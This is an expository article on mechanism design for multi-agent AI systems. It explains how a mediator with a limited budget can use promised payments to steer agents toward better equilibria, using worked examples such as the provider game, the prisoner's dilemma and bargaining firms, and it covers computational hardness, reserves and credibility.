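# Steering groups of AI agents with a limited budget of payments, and what is lost when their actions are hidden

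## The mediator, the agents and the two limits

When several self-interested agents act in the same setting, the best choice for each depends on what the others do, and the result can be bad for all of them. Game theory is the study of such situations. Some game theorists study what an outsider can do about a bad result without changing the rules, only by promising the agents payments that depend on how they behave. This matters for artificial intelligence because companies now deploy AI agents, programs built on language models that search, negotiate and buy on behalf of a person or a firm. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes a new economic layer in which such agents transact at scales and speeds beyond direct human oversight, and discusses how to design these markets so that people can still steer them.

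A developer or regulator trying to steer a group of interacting AI agents has a finite budget and often sees the results of the agents' actions but not the actions themselves. These limits raise two questions. The first is whether a fixed incentive budget can move the agents to a better equilibrium, meaning a pattern of behaviour that no agent has a reason to leave. The second is how much of this ability to steer remains when the payer sees only results.

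### Games, equilibria and welfare

A game in the technical sense consists of players, the actions open to each of them, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. *K-Implementation* (Monderer and Tennenholtz, 2004) introduces the problem with a small game. Two agents must each pick either a fast or a slow service provider, such as a machine or a communication line. An agent gets 6 if it is alone on the fast provider and 4 if it is alone on the slow one. If both pick the same provider, its speed halves, and so do their payoffs. In the table, agent 1's payoff comes first.

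| | Agent 2 picks fast | Agent 2 picks slow |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 picks fast | 3, 3 | 6, 4 |
| Agent 1 picks slow | 4, 6 | 2, 2 |

Welfare is the sum of the agents' payoffs, not counting anything an outsider pays them. It is 10 if the agents split up, 6 if they collide on the fast provider and 4 if they collide on the slow one.

A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies from which no agent gains by changing its own strategy alone. Splitting up between the two providers is an equilibrium, because moving would lower the payoff of the agent on the fast provider from 6 to 2 and of the agent on the slow one from 4 to 3. But there are two ways to split. Each agent prefers the one in which it gets the fast provider, and the game doesn't determine which one will occur.

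In a third equilibrium, the agents randomise. If each picks the fast provider with probability 4/5, each expects 3.6 from either choice and has no reason to change. This treats the agents equally, but they collide 68% of the time and expected welfare is 7.2 instead of 10.

Dominance is a more demanding property than equilibrium. One strategy dominates another if it is at least as good whatever the other agents do, and sometimes better. A dominant strategy dominates every alternative. Neither agent has one in the provider game, since the best choice is always the provider that the other agent has left free. To play its part in an equilibrium, an agent has to expect the others to play theirs, which is a strong assumption when there are several equilibria. An agent with a dominant strategy does not need to predict what the others will do. Monderer and Tennenholtz therefore assume only that agents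 avoid dominated strategies.

The payoffs in these models are in money or something that works like it, so a payment of 2 from outside adds 2 to the agent's payoff. When the agents are AI, papers differ on whose payoff this is. Madmon and Tennenholtz, in *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, treat the people or firms who deploy the agents as the players, and their choices of model, prompts and tools as the actions. Other work treats the language model itself as the player and states the payoffs in its prompt. A payment can only influence a player that cares about it, and it seems more likely that a firm cares about money than that a model cares about points described in its prompt.

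### Two different failures

Agents can end up badly in two ways, and they call for different remedies.

In one of them, a good equilibrium exists but the agents settle on a worse one. The randomised equilibrium of the provider game is an example, but the standard example is the stag hunt. A hunter who goes after hare gets 1/2 for certain, while a hunter who goes after stag gets 1 if everyone else does too and nothing otherwise. Everyone hunting stag is an equilibrium, and so is everyone hunting hare, which gives half the welfare. Nobody wants to be the only one to switch from hare to stag. The agents' interests do not really conflict, but each agent lacks a reason to trust that the others will switch.

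The other failure is that the good outcome is not an equilibrium at all. This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) gives the usual payoffs:

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Player 1 defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting is dominant because it gives a player 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. So two rational players get 1 each, for a welfare of 2, when mutual cooperation would have given them 6. Trust does not help, because a player who is certain that the other will cooperate still gains by defecting.

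In Madmon and Tennenholtz's version with bargaining agents, each of two firms chooses between an expensive model and a cheap one, and the second firm can also give its agent a tool that looks up market prices. With the payoffs they assume, the only equilibrium is for both firms to choose the cheap model and the second to add the tool, and each firm earns 3.90. Both firms would earn more, 3.91 and 4.23, with two expensive models and no tool.

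Language models fail in both ways. Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GT-HarmBench*, turned entries from a catalogue of AI risks into 1,535 short scenarios, each with the structure of a known game, and gave them to 15 models, the newest from late 2025. For example, a race to build autonomous weapons becomes a prisoner's dilemma, and the adoption of safe practices becomes a stag hunt. On average, the models made the welfare-maximising choice 47% of the time in the prisoner's dilemmas and 57% of the time in the stag hunts. In the prisoner's dilemmas, individual models ranged from 2% for Grok 4.1 Fast to 98% for Claude Opus 4.5. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, used games without the high-stakes stories, and all six of their models always defected when the game was played only once.

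The 98% is good news because a model that cooperates in a prisoner's dilemma needs no payment to do so. But such a model is not maximising its own payoffs, and most of the theory of payments assumes that agents do.

### What the mediator can and cannot do

The outside party is called an interested party, principal, designer or, most often in recent work, mediator. It wants the agents to play a target combination of actions, one for each agent. The target may be the combination with the highest welfare, or just the one the mediator prefers.

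Monderer and Tennenholtz deliberately give their mediator little power. It cannot set up a new game, remove actions, force anyone to obey or make the agents pay. Its only power comes from the agents believing its promises to pay them certain amounts if certain things happen. Their examples are a network manager who cannot rewrite the communication protocol and a broker who cannot change the rules of someone else's auction.

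In other work, some mediators can charge as well as pay. A platform that already bills for each call to a model can raise the price of a choice to discourage it, and it can pay in compute credits, discounts or priority access instead of cash. Madmon and Tennenholtz point out that open-source and decentralised systems often have no central authority able to collect or enforce anything. They also note that a ban is mathematically a penalty so large that nobody would choose the action. A mediator whose penalties are capped therefore lacks the power to ban, even if it can charge.

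Some mediators can also make recommendations, which are private suggestions of an action that the agent is free to ignore. In the provider game, the mediator could toss a coin to decide which agent to tell "fast" and which to tell "slow". Each agent does best to follow its suggestion if it expects the other to do the same. Each then gets 5 on average, compared with 3.6 when they randomise separately.

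A mediator that only pays, charges or advises leaves every decision with the agents. Tewolde and colleagues use the word "mediator" for a third party with more power. Agents can hand over their decision to it, and it then acts for them.

### Four meanings of a budget

"The mediator has a budget of 10" can mean at least four things. Suppose the mediator promises agent 1 a payment of 10 if both agents pick the fast provider.

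The realised payment is what the mediator actually pays, given what the agents do. Here it is 10 if they collide on the fast provider and zero otherwise.

The reserve is the most that the mediator could have to pay under its promises, whatever the agents do. Here it is 10, even if the agents always split up and the mediator never pays anything. Such a promise is free if only realised payments count, but not if the mediator has to set the money aside. Monderer and Tennenholtz measure cost by realised payments, but they warn that if the system can fail, the mediator might have to honour offers it had expected never to pay.

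When the game repeats, a limit on payments can mean two more things. *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (Zhang, Farina and colleagues, 2023) studies agents that learn from round to round, and it uses both a cap and a total. The cap limits what the mediator may offer any one agent in a single round, and the total limits the sum of what it pays over all rounds.

These can differ greatly. Suppose the agents play 1,000 rounds with the same promise in force each time, which a cap of 10 allows. If the agents collide on the fast provider 20 times and split up from then on, the mediator pays 200 in total, or 0.2 per round. But it had to reserve 10,000 for the whole run, unless it had kept the right to withdraw the promise. A regulator with an annual appropriation would reach the limit on the total first, while a platform that may give out only so many credits per transaction would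 reach the cap first.

### Four levels of observation

A mediator can base payments only on what it observes. The promise of 10 for a collision on the fast provider has no effect if the mediator can't tell whether there was a collision. Even a mediator that sees every action may not know the agents' payoffs.

At the most informative level, the mediator sees each agent's full strategy, which specifies what the agent would do in every situation it might face, including the odds it uses if it randomises. In the provider game, the mediator would see that an agent picks the fast provider with probability 4/5, not just that it did so today. Monderer and Tennenholtz give the example of a system administrator who runs algorithms that users submit and may read them but not alter them. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) studies an AI version, in which language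 models submit readable computer programs instead of actions.

One level down, the mediator sees the agents' actions, such as which provider each one picked, but not the reasoning or any randomization behind them. For example, a platform might see whether each of two firms has set its negotiating agent to communicate in free-form language or a structured protocol, but not how the firms decided. The platform can still pay the firms for choosing the same format.

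The path of play becomes a separate level when a game has several steps. Suppose agent 1 picks its provider first and agent 2 responds. The mediator sees that agent 1 picked the fast provider and agent 2 picked the slow one. It does not see what agent 2 would have done if agent 1 had picked the slow provider, and that response may be why agent 1 picked the fast one. When all agents move once and at the same time, the path is the list of their actions, and the two levels are the same.

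In Microsoft's simulated *Magentic Marketplace*, for example, AI agents for customers and businesses send their searches, messages, proposals and payments through one central server. The operator could log every offer that a customer's agent accepted, but not how the agent would have answered an offer that no business made.

The term "outcome-level feedback" in *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (Yorulmaz and Başar, 2026) can be misleading. The mediator in that paper sees the path of play, meaning where the game ended and the decision points each player passed on the way. That is much more than economists who study contracts mean by an outcome.

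A mediator that sees only outcomes has to infer the actions behind them. *The Pseudo-Dimension of Contracts* (2025) states the standard model for a single agent. The agent picks an action that costs it something, and the action leads to one of several outcomes. The principal sees the outcome but not the action, which economists call hidden action, so it can only attach a payment to each outcome. With several agents the inference is harder, because the outcome also depends on what the others did. In the provider game, for example, a mediator might see only how much work got done in a day. A low figure could mean that the agents collided, or that they split up and a machine broke down.

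Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, built a game of this kind for language models. In the two-agent version, each agent chooses from a list of options. One option is secretly unsafe, and only the other agent can find out which. An agent that checks pays 0.10 and gives up the chance to earn 0.35 on a task of its own. It can then post an anonymous warning on a shared board. The team succeeds if both agents choose the best safe option. Someone who sees only that the team succeeded cannot tell which agent paid for the check. Perhaps neither did, since an agent can also choose correctly by guessing or by noticing that the most attractive option tends to be the unsafe one.

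## What a promise of payment can achieve and what it costs

A mediator is strongest when it sees every agent's action, knows every agent's payoffs and can count on the agents to believe it. For this case, Monderer and Tennenholtz worked out which outcomes promises of payment can bring about and what each one costs. Some outcomes cost nothing, and the cost of the others depends on how much each agent would gain by deviating, which can be very different from how much good the outcome does.

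### What counts as implementing a target

The mediator announces a schedule of payments that promises each agent i an amount Vᵢ(x), which may be zero, for each combination of actions x. The agents then face a new game in which agent i's payoff is Uᵢ(x) + Vᵢ(x), its original payoff plus the payment. Rational agents will not use strategies that are dominated in this new game. The schedule implements a target if every combination of the remaining strategies belongs to the target. The target can be a single combination or a set of combinations that the mediator finds equally acceptable.

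A schedule is a k-implementation if, in addition, the payments at each remaining combination add up to no more than k. The implementation price of a target is the smallest k for which a k-implementation exists (strictly, the greatest lower bound, since the mediator may have to pay slightly more than the price). Payments promised at combinations that rational agents will never play do not count towards k, however large they are.

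The definition assumes that payments are never negative, that the mediator observes the agents' actions, and that the agents believe its promises and avoid dominated strategies. Eidenbenz, Pignolet and colleagues (2011), in *Cost and Complexity of Harnessing Games with Payments*, also spell out that the mediator must know the agents' payoffs and that the agents must not collude.

A language model that cooperates in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma violates even the modest assumption that agents avoid dominated strategies. The theory may still describe the behavior of the firm that deploys the model.

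### Outcomes that cost nothing

In the provider game, both ways of splitting up are equilibria, and the agents may miss both. Suppose the mediator wants agent 1 on the fast provider and agent 2 on the slow one. It promises agent 1 a payment of 10 if both agents pick the fast provider, and it promises agent 2 a payment of 10 if both pick the slow one. The payoffs become:

| | Agent 2 picks fast | Agent 2 picks slow |
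|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 picks fast | 13, 3 | 6, 4 |
| Agent 1 picks slow | 4, 6 | 2, 12 |

Agent 1 now does better on the fast provider whatever agent 2 does, with 13 instead of 4 in one case and 6 instead of 2 in the other. Agent 2 does better on the slow provider, with 4 instead of 3 or 12 instead of 6. Both have a dominant strategy, so they split up and neither promise falls due. Welfare is 10, compared with an expected 7.2 when the agents randomise, and the mediator has paid nothing. (Promises of 1 and 4 would have been enough.)

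This works because each promise protects an agent against the other's choice. Agent 1's only reason to avoid the fast provider was that agent 2 might pick it too. With the promise, agent 1 gets its best outcome if both pick it.

The stag hunt has the same solution. With two hunters, the mediator promises to pay 1 to a hunter who goes after stag while the other goes after hare. Hunting stag then yields 1 whatever the other hunter does, compared with 1/2 for hare, so both hunt stag and the mediator again pays nothing. Eidenbenz and colleagues compare such promises to insurance, which seems right, except that the promise also prevents the outcome it covers.

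Madmon and Tennenholtz apply the idea to two firms choosing a communication format for their negotiating agents. Firm 1 prefers free-form language and firm 2 prefers a structured protocol. If both choose language, firm 1 gets 5 and firm 2 gets 3. If both choose the protocol, these payoffs are reversed, and if they choose differently, each loses 2. In the equilibrium where both firms randomise, they mismatch about half the time, and their combined expected payoff is 11/6, compared with 8 when they match. The mediator promises a bonus of 8 to whichever firm chooses language while the other chooses the protocol. This makes language the dominant choice for both firms, so both choose it and the mediator never pays the bonus.

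The mediator could have steered them to the structured protocol at the same cost. Welfare is 8 either way, but the mediator's choice of target decides which firm gets 5 and which gets 3.

### The price of a single target

Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma is not free, and Monderer and Tennenholtz prove a formula that covers both kinds of case. Take any single combination of actions z as the target. Let gᵢ(z) be the most that agent i could gain by changing its own action while all the others stay at z:

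gᵢ(z) = max over xᵢ of [Uᵢ(xᵢ, z₋ᵢ) − Uᵢ(z)]

Here xᵢ runs over all of agent i's actions, and z₋ᵢ stands for what the other agents do in the target. Since xᵢ can also be agent i's own target action, gᵢ(z) is never below zero. In a game with n agents, the price of the target is the sum of these gains:

k(z) = g₁(z) + g₂(z) + … + gₙ(z)

The first step of the proof is to show that no schedule can be cheaper. If z is the only combination left after the agents discard dominated strategies, then each agent's target action must dominate all its alternatives, and so be at least as good as the best of them when the others play their part in z. Payments are never negative, so the mediator cannot make the alternatives worse. It can only make the target action better, which at z takes a payment of at least gᵢ(z) to agent i. Summing over the agents gives the formula as a lower bound.

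The second step shows that this amount is enough. The mediator promises each agent exactly gᵢ(z) at the target, which makes the target action as good as the best alternative there. When agent i plays its target action but someone else does not, the mediator promises agent i enough to make the target action strictly better than any alternative. The target action is then never worse than another action and sometimes better, so it is dominant. All agents play it, and the mediator never has to pay the large promises. This step requires every agent to have at least two actions, because otherwise there may be no combination for which to make the large promises.

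The formula also holds when agents choose from a continuous range, such as a price between 0 and 100, as long as payoffs vary continuously with the choices.

A mediator would save no money by making z one equilibrium among several and hoping that the agents find it. It would still have to pay each agent gᵢ(z) at the target, or the agent would leave. Making the target dominant requires extra promises, but these never fall due, so they add to the reserve and not to the realised payment.

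One weakness is that, at the target, the promised payment only creates a tie between complying and deviating. An agent that is certain the others will comply loses nothing by deviating, so the theory relies on it to reject a dominated action anyway. A careful mediator would add a little to each payment to break the tie.

### Free outcomes are the equilibria, including the bad ones

The formula has a simple corollary. The price of z is a sum of terms that are never negative, so it is zero exactly when every term is zero. That means no agent can gain by changing its action alone, which is the definition of a Nash equilibrium. So a single combination of actions has price zero if and only if it is a Nash equilibrium. (The result extends to equilibria in which agents randomise, but only if the mediator can see the odds they use.)

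This addresses the first of the two failures, in which a good equilibrium exists but the agents settle on a worse one. A trusted, well-informed mediator can fix it without paying anything.

But the corollary is equally true of bad equilibria. Everyone hunting hare also has price zero. Eidenbenz and colleagues give a nastier example, based on a prisoner's dilemma with a third option. The police hold two bank robbers and lack the evidence to convict them of the robbery. Each robber can stay silent, testify against the other, or confess, which gives the police enough to convict both. The payoffs are the years that each robber saves from a maximum sentence of four:

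| | Robber 2 silent | Robber 2 testifies | Robber 2 confesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robber 1 silent | 3, 3 | 0, 4 | 0, 0 |
| Robber 1 testifies | 4, 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Robber 1 confesses | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Testifying is dominant, so both robbers testify and serve three years each. Both confessing is also an equilibrium, because once one robber has confessed, the other serves the full four years whatever he does. The police commander then offers each robber a reward for confessing. If his accomplice testifies, he gets two years off. If his accomplice stays silent, he goes free and gets a share of the loot worth as much to him as another year of freedom. Confessing becomes dominant, so both confess and serve the full four years. The commander owes them nothing, because each reward is due only if the accomplice testifies or stays silent.

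Before the offer, confessing was a dominated strategy, so no rational robber would have chosen it. The commander moved two rational agents to an outcome that is worse for both, only by promising rewards and without paying any. The theory applies whether or not the mediator means well.

### The price of cooperation

Mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma is not an equilibrium, so its price is positive. Two cooperators get 3 each, but either could get 5 by defecting. Each would gain 2, so the price is 2 + 2 = 4.

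The mediator can achieve this by promising to pay 2 to any player who cooperates. Against a cooperator, cooperating now yields 5, the same as defecting. Against a defector, it yields 2, compared with 1 for defecting. Cooperation is therefore dominant, so both players cooperate and the mediator pays 4. In the provider game, the mediator never has to pay what it promised, however often the agents play, but here it pays every time, so 1,000 plays cost it 4,000.

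Eidenbenz and colleagues propose a measure called leverage to judge whether the payments are worthwhile. It is welfare at the new outcome, minus the payments, minus the highest welfare that rational agents could have reached without the mediator. If the result is negative, they set leverage to zero, since the mediator can stay out. In this prisoner's dilemma leverage is 6 − 4 − 2 = 0, so a mediator that values its own money as much as the agents' welfare breaks even. In their version of the game, a player who defects against a cooperator gets 4 instead of 5. This slightly smaller temptation to defect reduces the payments needed to 2 and raises leverage to 2, which makes paying for cooperation worthwhile.

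Leverage counts each payment as a loss, which is debatable because the agents receive the money. This makes sense for a company that pays out of its own profits. A regulator with a fixed budget for these payments would mostly want to know whether the price fits within it.

If the mediator has less than 4 to spend per play, it can still pay player 1 to cooperate while player 2 defects. Player 2 needs no payment because defecting is already its best response. Player 1 gets 0 and could get 1 by defecting, so a payment of 1 is enough. Welfare rises from 2 to 5, and leverage is 5 − 1 − 2 = 2, higher than for mutual cooperation. Counting the payment, player 1 ends up with 1, the same as when both defect, and player 2 ends up with 5. Neither is worse off, but the mediator is paying player 1 to put up with exploitation by player 2. A mediator that cares about fairness would need an objective other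 than the sum of payoffs.

### Choosing a target under a budget

A mediator can use the price formula to compute the price of each combination of actions. It then rules out those it can't afford and picks the best of the rest.

Madmon and Tennenholtz's game of two firms with bargaining agents is a good illustration. Only firm 2 can add the tool that looks up market prices. These are the full payoffs, with firm 1's first:

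| | Firm 1: expensive | Firm 1: cheap |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 2: expensive, no tool | 3.91, 4.23 | 4.84, 2.24 |
| Firm 2: cheap, no tool | 3.41, 4.81 | 4.62, 3.85 |
| Firm 2: expensive, tool | 2.82, 4.64 | 4.05, 2.36 |
| Firm 2: cheap, tool | 2.51, 5.04 | 3.90, 3.90 |

The cheap model is dominant for firm 1, and the cheap model with the tool is dominant for firm 2. Without a mediator, the firms end up in the bottom right corner with a welfare of 7.80.

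Both firms would earn more in the top left corner, where they use expensive models without the tool, and welfare would be 8.14. But firm 1 could then gain 4.84 − 3.91 = 0.93 by switching to the cheap model, and firm 2 could gain 5.04 − 4.23 = 0.81 by switching to the cheap model with the tool. Offsetting both gains to keep the firms there would cost 0.93 + 0.81 = 1.74, for an improvement of 0.34.

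The full price list, in order of welfare, looks like this:

| Firm 1 | Firm 2 | Welfare | Firm 1's gain from leaving | Firm 2's gain from leaving | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap | Cheap, no tool | 8.47 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Expensive | Cheap, no tool | 8.22 | 1.21 | 0.23 | 1.44 |
| Expensive | Expensive, no tool | 8.14 | 0.93 | 0.81 | 1.74 |
| Cheap | Cheap, tool | 7.80 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Expensive | Cheap, tool | 7.55 | 1.39 | 0 | 1.39 |
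| Expensive | Expensive, tool | 7.46 | 1.23 | 0.40 | 1.63 |
| Cheap | Expensive, no tool | 7.08 | 0 | 1.66 | 1.66 |
| Cheap | Expensive, tool | 6.41 | 0 | 1.54 | 1.54 |

Welfare is highest, at 8.47, when both firms use cheap models and firm 2 drops the tool. The only payment needed is 0.05 to firm 2, and every other outcome except the equilibrium costs more. A mediator with a smaller budget therefore cannot improve on the equilibrium, and one with a larger budget cannot raise welfare any further. Getting the firms to use expensive models instead would cost about 35 times as much and improve welfare less.

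The price is low because firm 2 gains little from using the tool. In Madmon and Tennenholtz's specification, the tool costs firm 2 about 0.91 and adds only 0.24 to the surplus that the firms divide, so each use destroys 0.67 of welfare. Firm 2 uses it anyway because it also shifts about 8% of the surplus from firm 1 to firm 2. After paying for the tool, firm 2 gains 0.05, while firm 1 loses 0.72. The mediator has to replace only firm 2's gain of 0.05 to persuade it to stop.

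The expensive models raise the joint surplus, but a firm that buys one bears the whole cost and shares the benefit with the other firm. Each firm therefore has a strong private incentive to switch back, and the mediator has to offer it more than it would gain by switching.

A payment prevents the most harm for its size when an agent gains little from something that harms the others a lot. The payoffs in this example are invented, and real markets may not offer such cases. Still, a mediator will often learn more about the payment needed to stop a harmful practice by estimating what each agent gains from it than by studying only the harm.

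Madmon and Tennenholtz also consider a platform that forbids the tool. The firms then settle on the same two cheap models without payment, but firm 2 earns 3.85 instead of 3.90. The payment of 0.05 exactly covers the difference, so nobody has reason to object.

### Accepting any of several outcomes

A mediator often finds several outcomes acceptable and doesn't care which of them occurs. Steering the agents into this set never costs more than steering them to the cheapest single outcome in it, because the mediator could always aim for that one, and sometimes it costs much less.

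Suppose two agents can each work on server A, work on server B or stay idle. Agent 1 earns 10 if they work on the same server, and agent 2 earns 10 if they work on different ones. If both stay idle, each gets 1.

| | Agent 2 on A | Agent 2 on B | Agent 2 idle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 on A | 10, 0 | 0, 10 | 0, 0 |
| Agent 1 on B | 0, 10 | 10, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Agent 1 idle | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

The mediator wants both agents to work and has no preference between the servers. Each of the four outcomes in which both work has a price of 10, because one agent always gets 0 and could get 10 by moving to the other server. The mediator doesn't need to prevent these moves, so it can instead promise 2 to any agent that works while the other is idle. Working on server A is then at least as good as idling in every case, and better in some. Neither agent will idle, so the mediator never has to pay,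 and the set of four outcomes has a price of 0.

Eidenbenz and colleagues give an example in which steering agents to a set of four outcomes costs 2, while steering them to any single one of the four costs 11, and they note that this gap can be arbitrarily large. A mediator that names one exact outcome has to pay agents not to switch to others it would have liked equally well.

Chen, Layegh Khavidaki and colleagues (2023), in *Game Implementation*, describe the sets that are free in this sense. Each agent has a list of acceptable strategies. The mediator can keep every agent to its list, without owing anything at any acceptable outcome, if each unacceptable strategy has a single acceptable replacement that is at least as good against every combination of the other agents' acceptable strategies. In the server game, working on A is such a replacement for idling. If each list has one entry,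 the condition is the definition of a Nash equilibrium, so this generalises the earlier corollary. Chen and colleagues suggest reading the lists as moral codes. A code that meets the condition sustains itself once the mediator has made its promises, because nobody gains by breaking it while the others follow it.

Some sets of outcomes, like "the agents use different providers", don't come from such lists. Any lists that allow both ways of splitting up also allow the agents to collide on either provider. Dominance removes individual strategies rather than combinations of them, so the mediator in the provider game has to settle on one of the two splits.

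When several outcomes remain possible, the cost is also uncertain. Monderer and Tennenholtz use the worst case, the largest total the mediator could owe at any remaining outcome, which is the figure a mediator with a hard spending limit needs. Eidenbenz and colleagues also study the average cost, assuming that agents who know only their own payoffs choose at random among their remaining strategies.

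### How hard it is to find the cheapest promises

The price of one target is easy to compute. With ten agents and four actions each, the mediator checks three alternatives per agent, or 30 in all. Finding the best target within a budget takes more work, because the same game has about a million combinations of actions. If the target is a set of acceptable outcomes, even computing the price of a given set can be hard.

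Monderer and Tennenholtz stated that this last problem is NP-hard, or at least as hard as a large class of search problems for which no known method stays fast as the problems grow. Their proof translated logical formulas into games. A mediator with a budget of 2 was supposed to be able to implement the acceptable set only if the formula could be made true by setting each variable to true or false.

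Eidenbenz and colleagues found that the proof was wrong, because the mediator can succeed with a budget of 2 even when no such assignment exists. The acceptable set contains outcomes in which agent 1 gets 2 and could get at most 3, while agent 2 already gets its best payoff of 101. By the price formula, each of these outcomes costs 1, regardless of the conditions the logical formula places on its variables.

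*Complexity and Algorithms of K-implementation* (Deng, Tang and Zheng, 2016) supplied correct proofs. The first uses six agents and formulas made of clauses, each with three alternatives, at least one of which must be true. Three of the agents choose among the variables and their negations. With a tiny budget, the mediator can remove only one of each pair, and the one it removes counts as true. A fourth agent has one unacceptable strategy for each clause. Removing that strategy costs next to nothing if at least one of the clause's alternatives has been removed, but at least 0.9 if all three remain. The mediator can therefore stay within its budget only by finding an assignment that makes every clause true. The second proof needs only two agents, but there a strategy also counts as dominated if a random mixture of other strategies beats it.

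Chen and colleagues closed the remaining gap by proving that the problem is NP-hard for two agents under the original definition, even with a budget of zero. In their construction, each unacceptable strategy stands for an item to cover, and its possible replacements stand for the groups that contain the item. A free schedule exists only if the mediator can choose groups that cover every item exactly once.

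With a budget of zero, the mediator has no payment amounts to optimise at the outcomes that remain. Chen and colleagues conclude that the difficulty is mainly in choosing which acceptable strategy should dominate each unacceptable one, since a choice that works for one strategy can rule out the choice needed for another. This fits their description of the free sets. A mediator can quickly check whether a particular set of lists is free, but one that would accept any part of a larger set may have to search through a huge number of smaller sets.

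Chen and colleagues show that the problem remains NP-hard even when every agent has at most two actions and its payoff depends on at most three others. Large populations of AI agents might look like this, with each agent dealing with only a few partners.

Monderer and Tennenholtz had hoped to avoid the difficulty with a stricter requirement, which they called exact implementation. It requires that the agents be left with all the acceptable strategies and no others. A mediator might want this to rule out a harmful practice without otherwise narrowing the agents' choices. It also seems easier to compute, because the mediator no longer has to decide which acceptable strategies to aim for.

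The smallest budget for exact implementation is also hard to compute, and two proposed algorithms for it failed. Monderer and Tennenholtz gave a fast algorithm that raises the payments at all acceptable outcomes together until every unacceptable strategy is dominated. Eidenbenz and colleagues found a game in which it spends 5 where 3 is enough. They proposed a slower algorithm that tries every way of matching unacceptable strategies with acceptable ones that could dominate them. Chen and colleagues found that this algorithm can also fail, because it does not check whether one acceptable strategy dominates another, which would lead the agent to drop a strategy the mediator wanted to keep. Their repair works for games in which each acceptable strategy can be assigned its own combination of the other agents' strategies outside the acceptable set. The mediator promises enough at that combination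 to make the strategy the best choice there, so it is not dominated, and never has to pay because the other agents do not play that combination. Chen and colleagues also proved that exact implementation is NP-hard, even for two agents.

NP-hardness concerns the worst case as games grow, and small games are easy to solve. The game with the two bargaining firms has only 45 ways to choose a non-empty list of strategies for each firm, and a computer can try them all instantly.

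For larger games, Deng and colleagues minimise the largest payment to any single agent instead of the total. They solve this version with mixed-integer linear programming, a standard optimisation technique that can be slow but often works in practice. They also give a fast algorithm for supermodular games, in which an agent gains more from raising its own action when the others raise theirs, as when several firms adopt the same technology.

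This version is useful for a platform that caps what any one agent can receive. It also bounds the original price, which is at least the largest single payment and at most that payment times the number of agents. With two agents, the mediator knows the price to within a factor of two. With a hundred agents, the guarantee is much weaker, although the approximation came close to the true price in Deng and colleagues' experiments.

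## Reserves, credibility and collusion

The agents in the provider game split up without the mediator paying anything, because each believes that the promised money would be available after a collision. A mediator with a budget therefore has to know how much money it must hold to back its promises, as well as how much it will spend. It also has to plan for agents that doubt it will pay, collide on purpose to collect the money, or collide by mistake.

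### The money behind a free promise

With a promise of 10 to each agent, the mediator needs a reserve of 10, but it could manage with less. If agent 2 is on the fast provider, agent 1 gets 3 by joining it and 4 by picking the slow one, so a promise of 1 makes up the difference. If agent 1 is on the slow provider, agent 2 gets 2 by joining it and 6 by picking the fast one, so agent 2 needs a promise of 4. With these promises the payoffs are:

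| | Agent 2 picks fast | Agent 2 picks slow |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 picks fast | 4, 3 | 6, 4 |
| Agent 1 picks slow | 4, 6 | 2, 6 |

The agents can't collide on both providers at once, so the mediator never owes both amounts. Its reserve is the larger of the two, 4. (In practice it would add a little to each promise to break the ties in the table.)

The algorithms of Eidenbenz and colleagues leave out the reserve and set to infinity any promised payment that should never fall due, which keeps the calculation simple. *Mechanism Design by Creditability* (Eidenbenz, Oswald and colleagues, 2007) considers a "bankrupt" mediator that looks for targets it can reach for free, but agents who knew it was bankrupt would ignore its promises.

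The reserve can also grow with the number of agents while the price stays at zero. In a stag hunt with 100 hunters, the mediator has to promise each stag hunter 1/2 if anyone hunts hare, so that stag becomes the dominant choice. If one hunter does hunt hare, the other 99 catch nothing and the mediator owes them 49.5 in total. Moving all the hunters from hare to stag raises welfare by 50, so the reserve must be almost as large as the gain.

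### Too little money or too little trust

Suppose the mediator in the provider game has only 3 to pay out. It can still promise agent 1 its payment of 1, which makes the fast provider dominant for agent 1. But it can't make the slow provider dominant for agent 2. If agent 1 chose the slow provider, agent 2 would get 5 by choosing it too, including the promised 3, and 6 by choosing the fast one.

The plan may still work. If agent 2 knows agent 1's payoffs and the promise made to it, agent 2 can work out that agent 1 will pick the fast provider, which makes the slow one agent 2's best reply. So a reserve of 1 is enough if agent 2 trusts agent 1 to be rational. The other 3 remove the need for that trust. With less than 1, neither agent has a dominant strategy, and each must guess what the other will do.

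Doubt has a similar effect. An agent that thinks the mediator will pay with probability p, and that cares about its average payoff, values a promise of V at p × V. If both agents think p is one half, the mediator has to promise 2 and 8 instead of 1 and 4, and its reserve doubles. Promises of 10 keep working until agent 2's confidence falls below 40%, which is one reason to promise more than the minimum. Larger promises only help against doubts about the mediator's honesty, though. A mediator known to hold 5 can't make its promise worth more than 5 by promising 10.

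A shared reserve that covers only part of the promises is vulnerable to a run, as a bank is. Suppose the mediator of the 100 hunters holds 10 and would divide it among everyone with a claim. If one hunter goes after hare, the other 99 get about 0.1 each, much less than the 0.5 each could have had from hare. The fund could pay 0.5 per head only if 20 or fewer hunters were still after stag. So a hunter who fears even one defection does better by defecting too, which is the problem the promises were supposed to solve.

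Even a rich mediator may prefer not to pay. Once the agents have collided, it has already missed its target, and paying gets it only a reputation for keeping its word. *Credible Mechanisms* (Akbarpour and Li, 2018) studies this kind of temptation in auctions, where the auctioneer talks to each bidder privately and can break the rules as long as no single bidder would notice. The paper calls a mechanism credible if following the rules is in the auctioneer's own interest. Among the sealed-bid auctions it considers, only the first-price auction, in which the winner pays its own bid and can therefore check the price, is credible.

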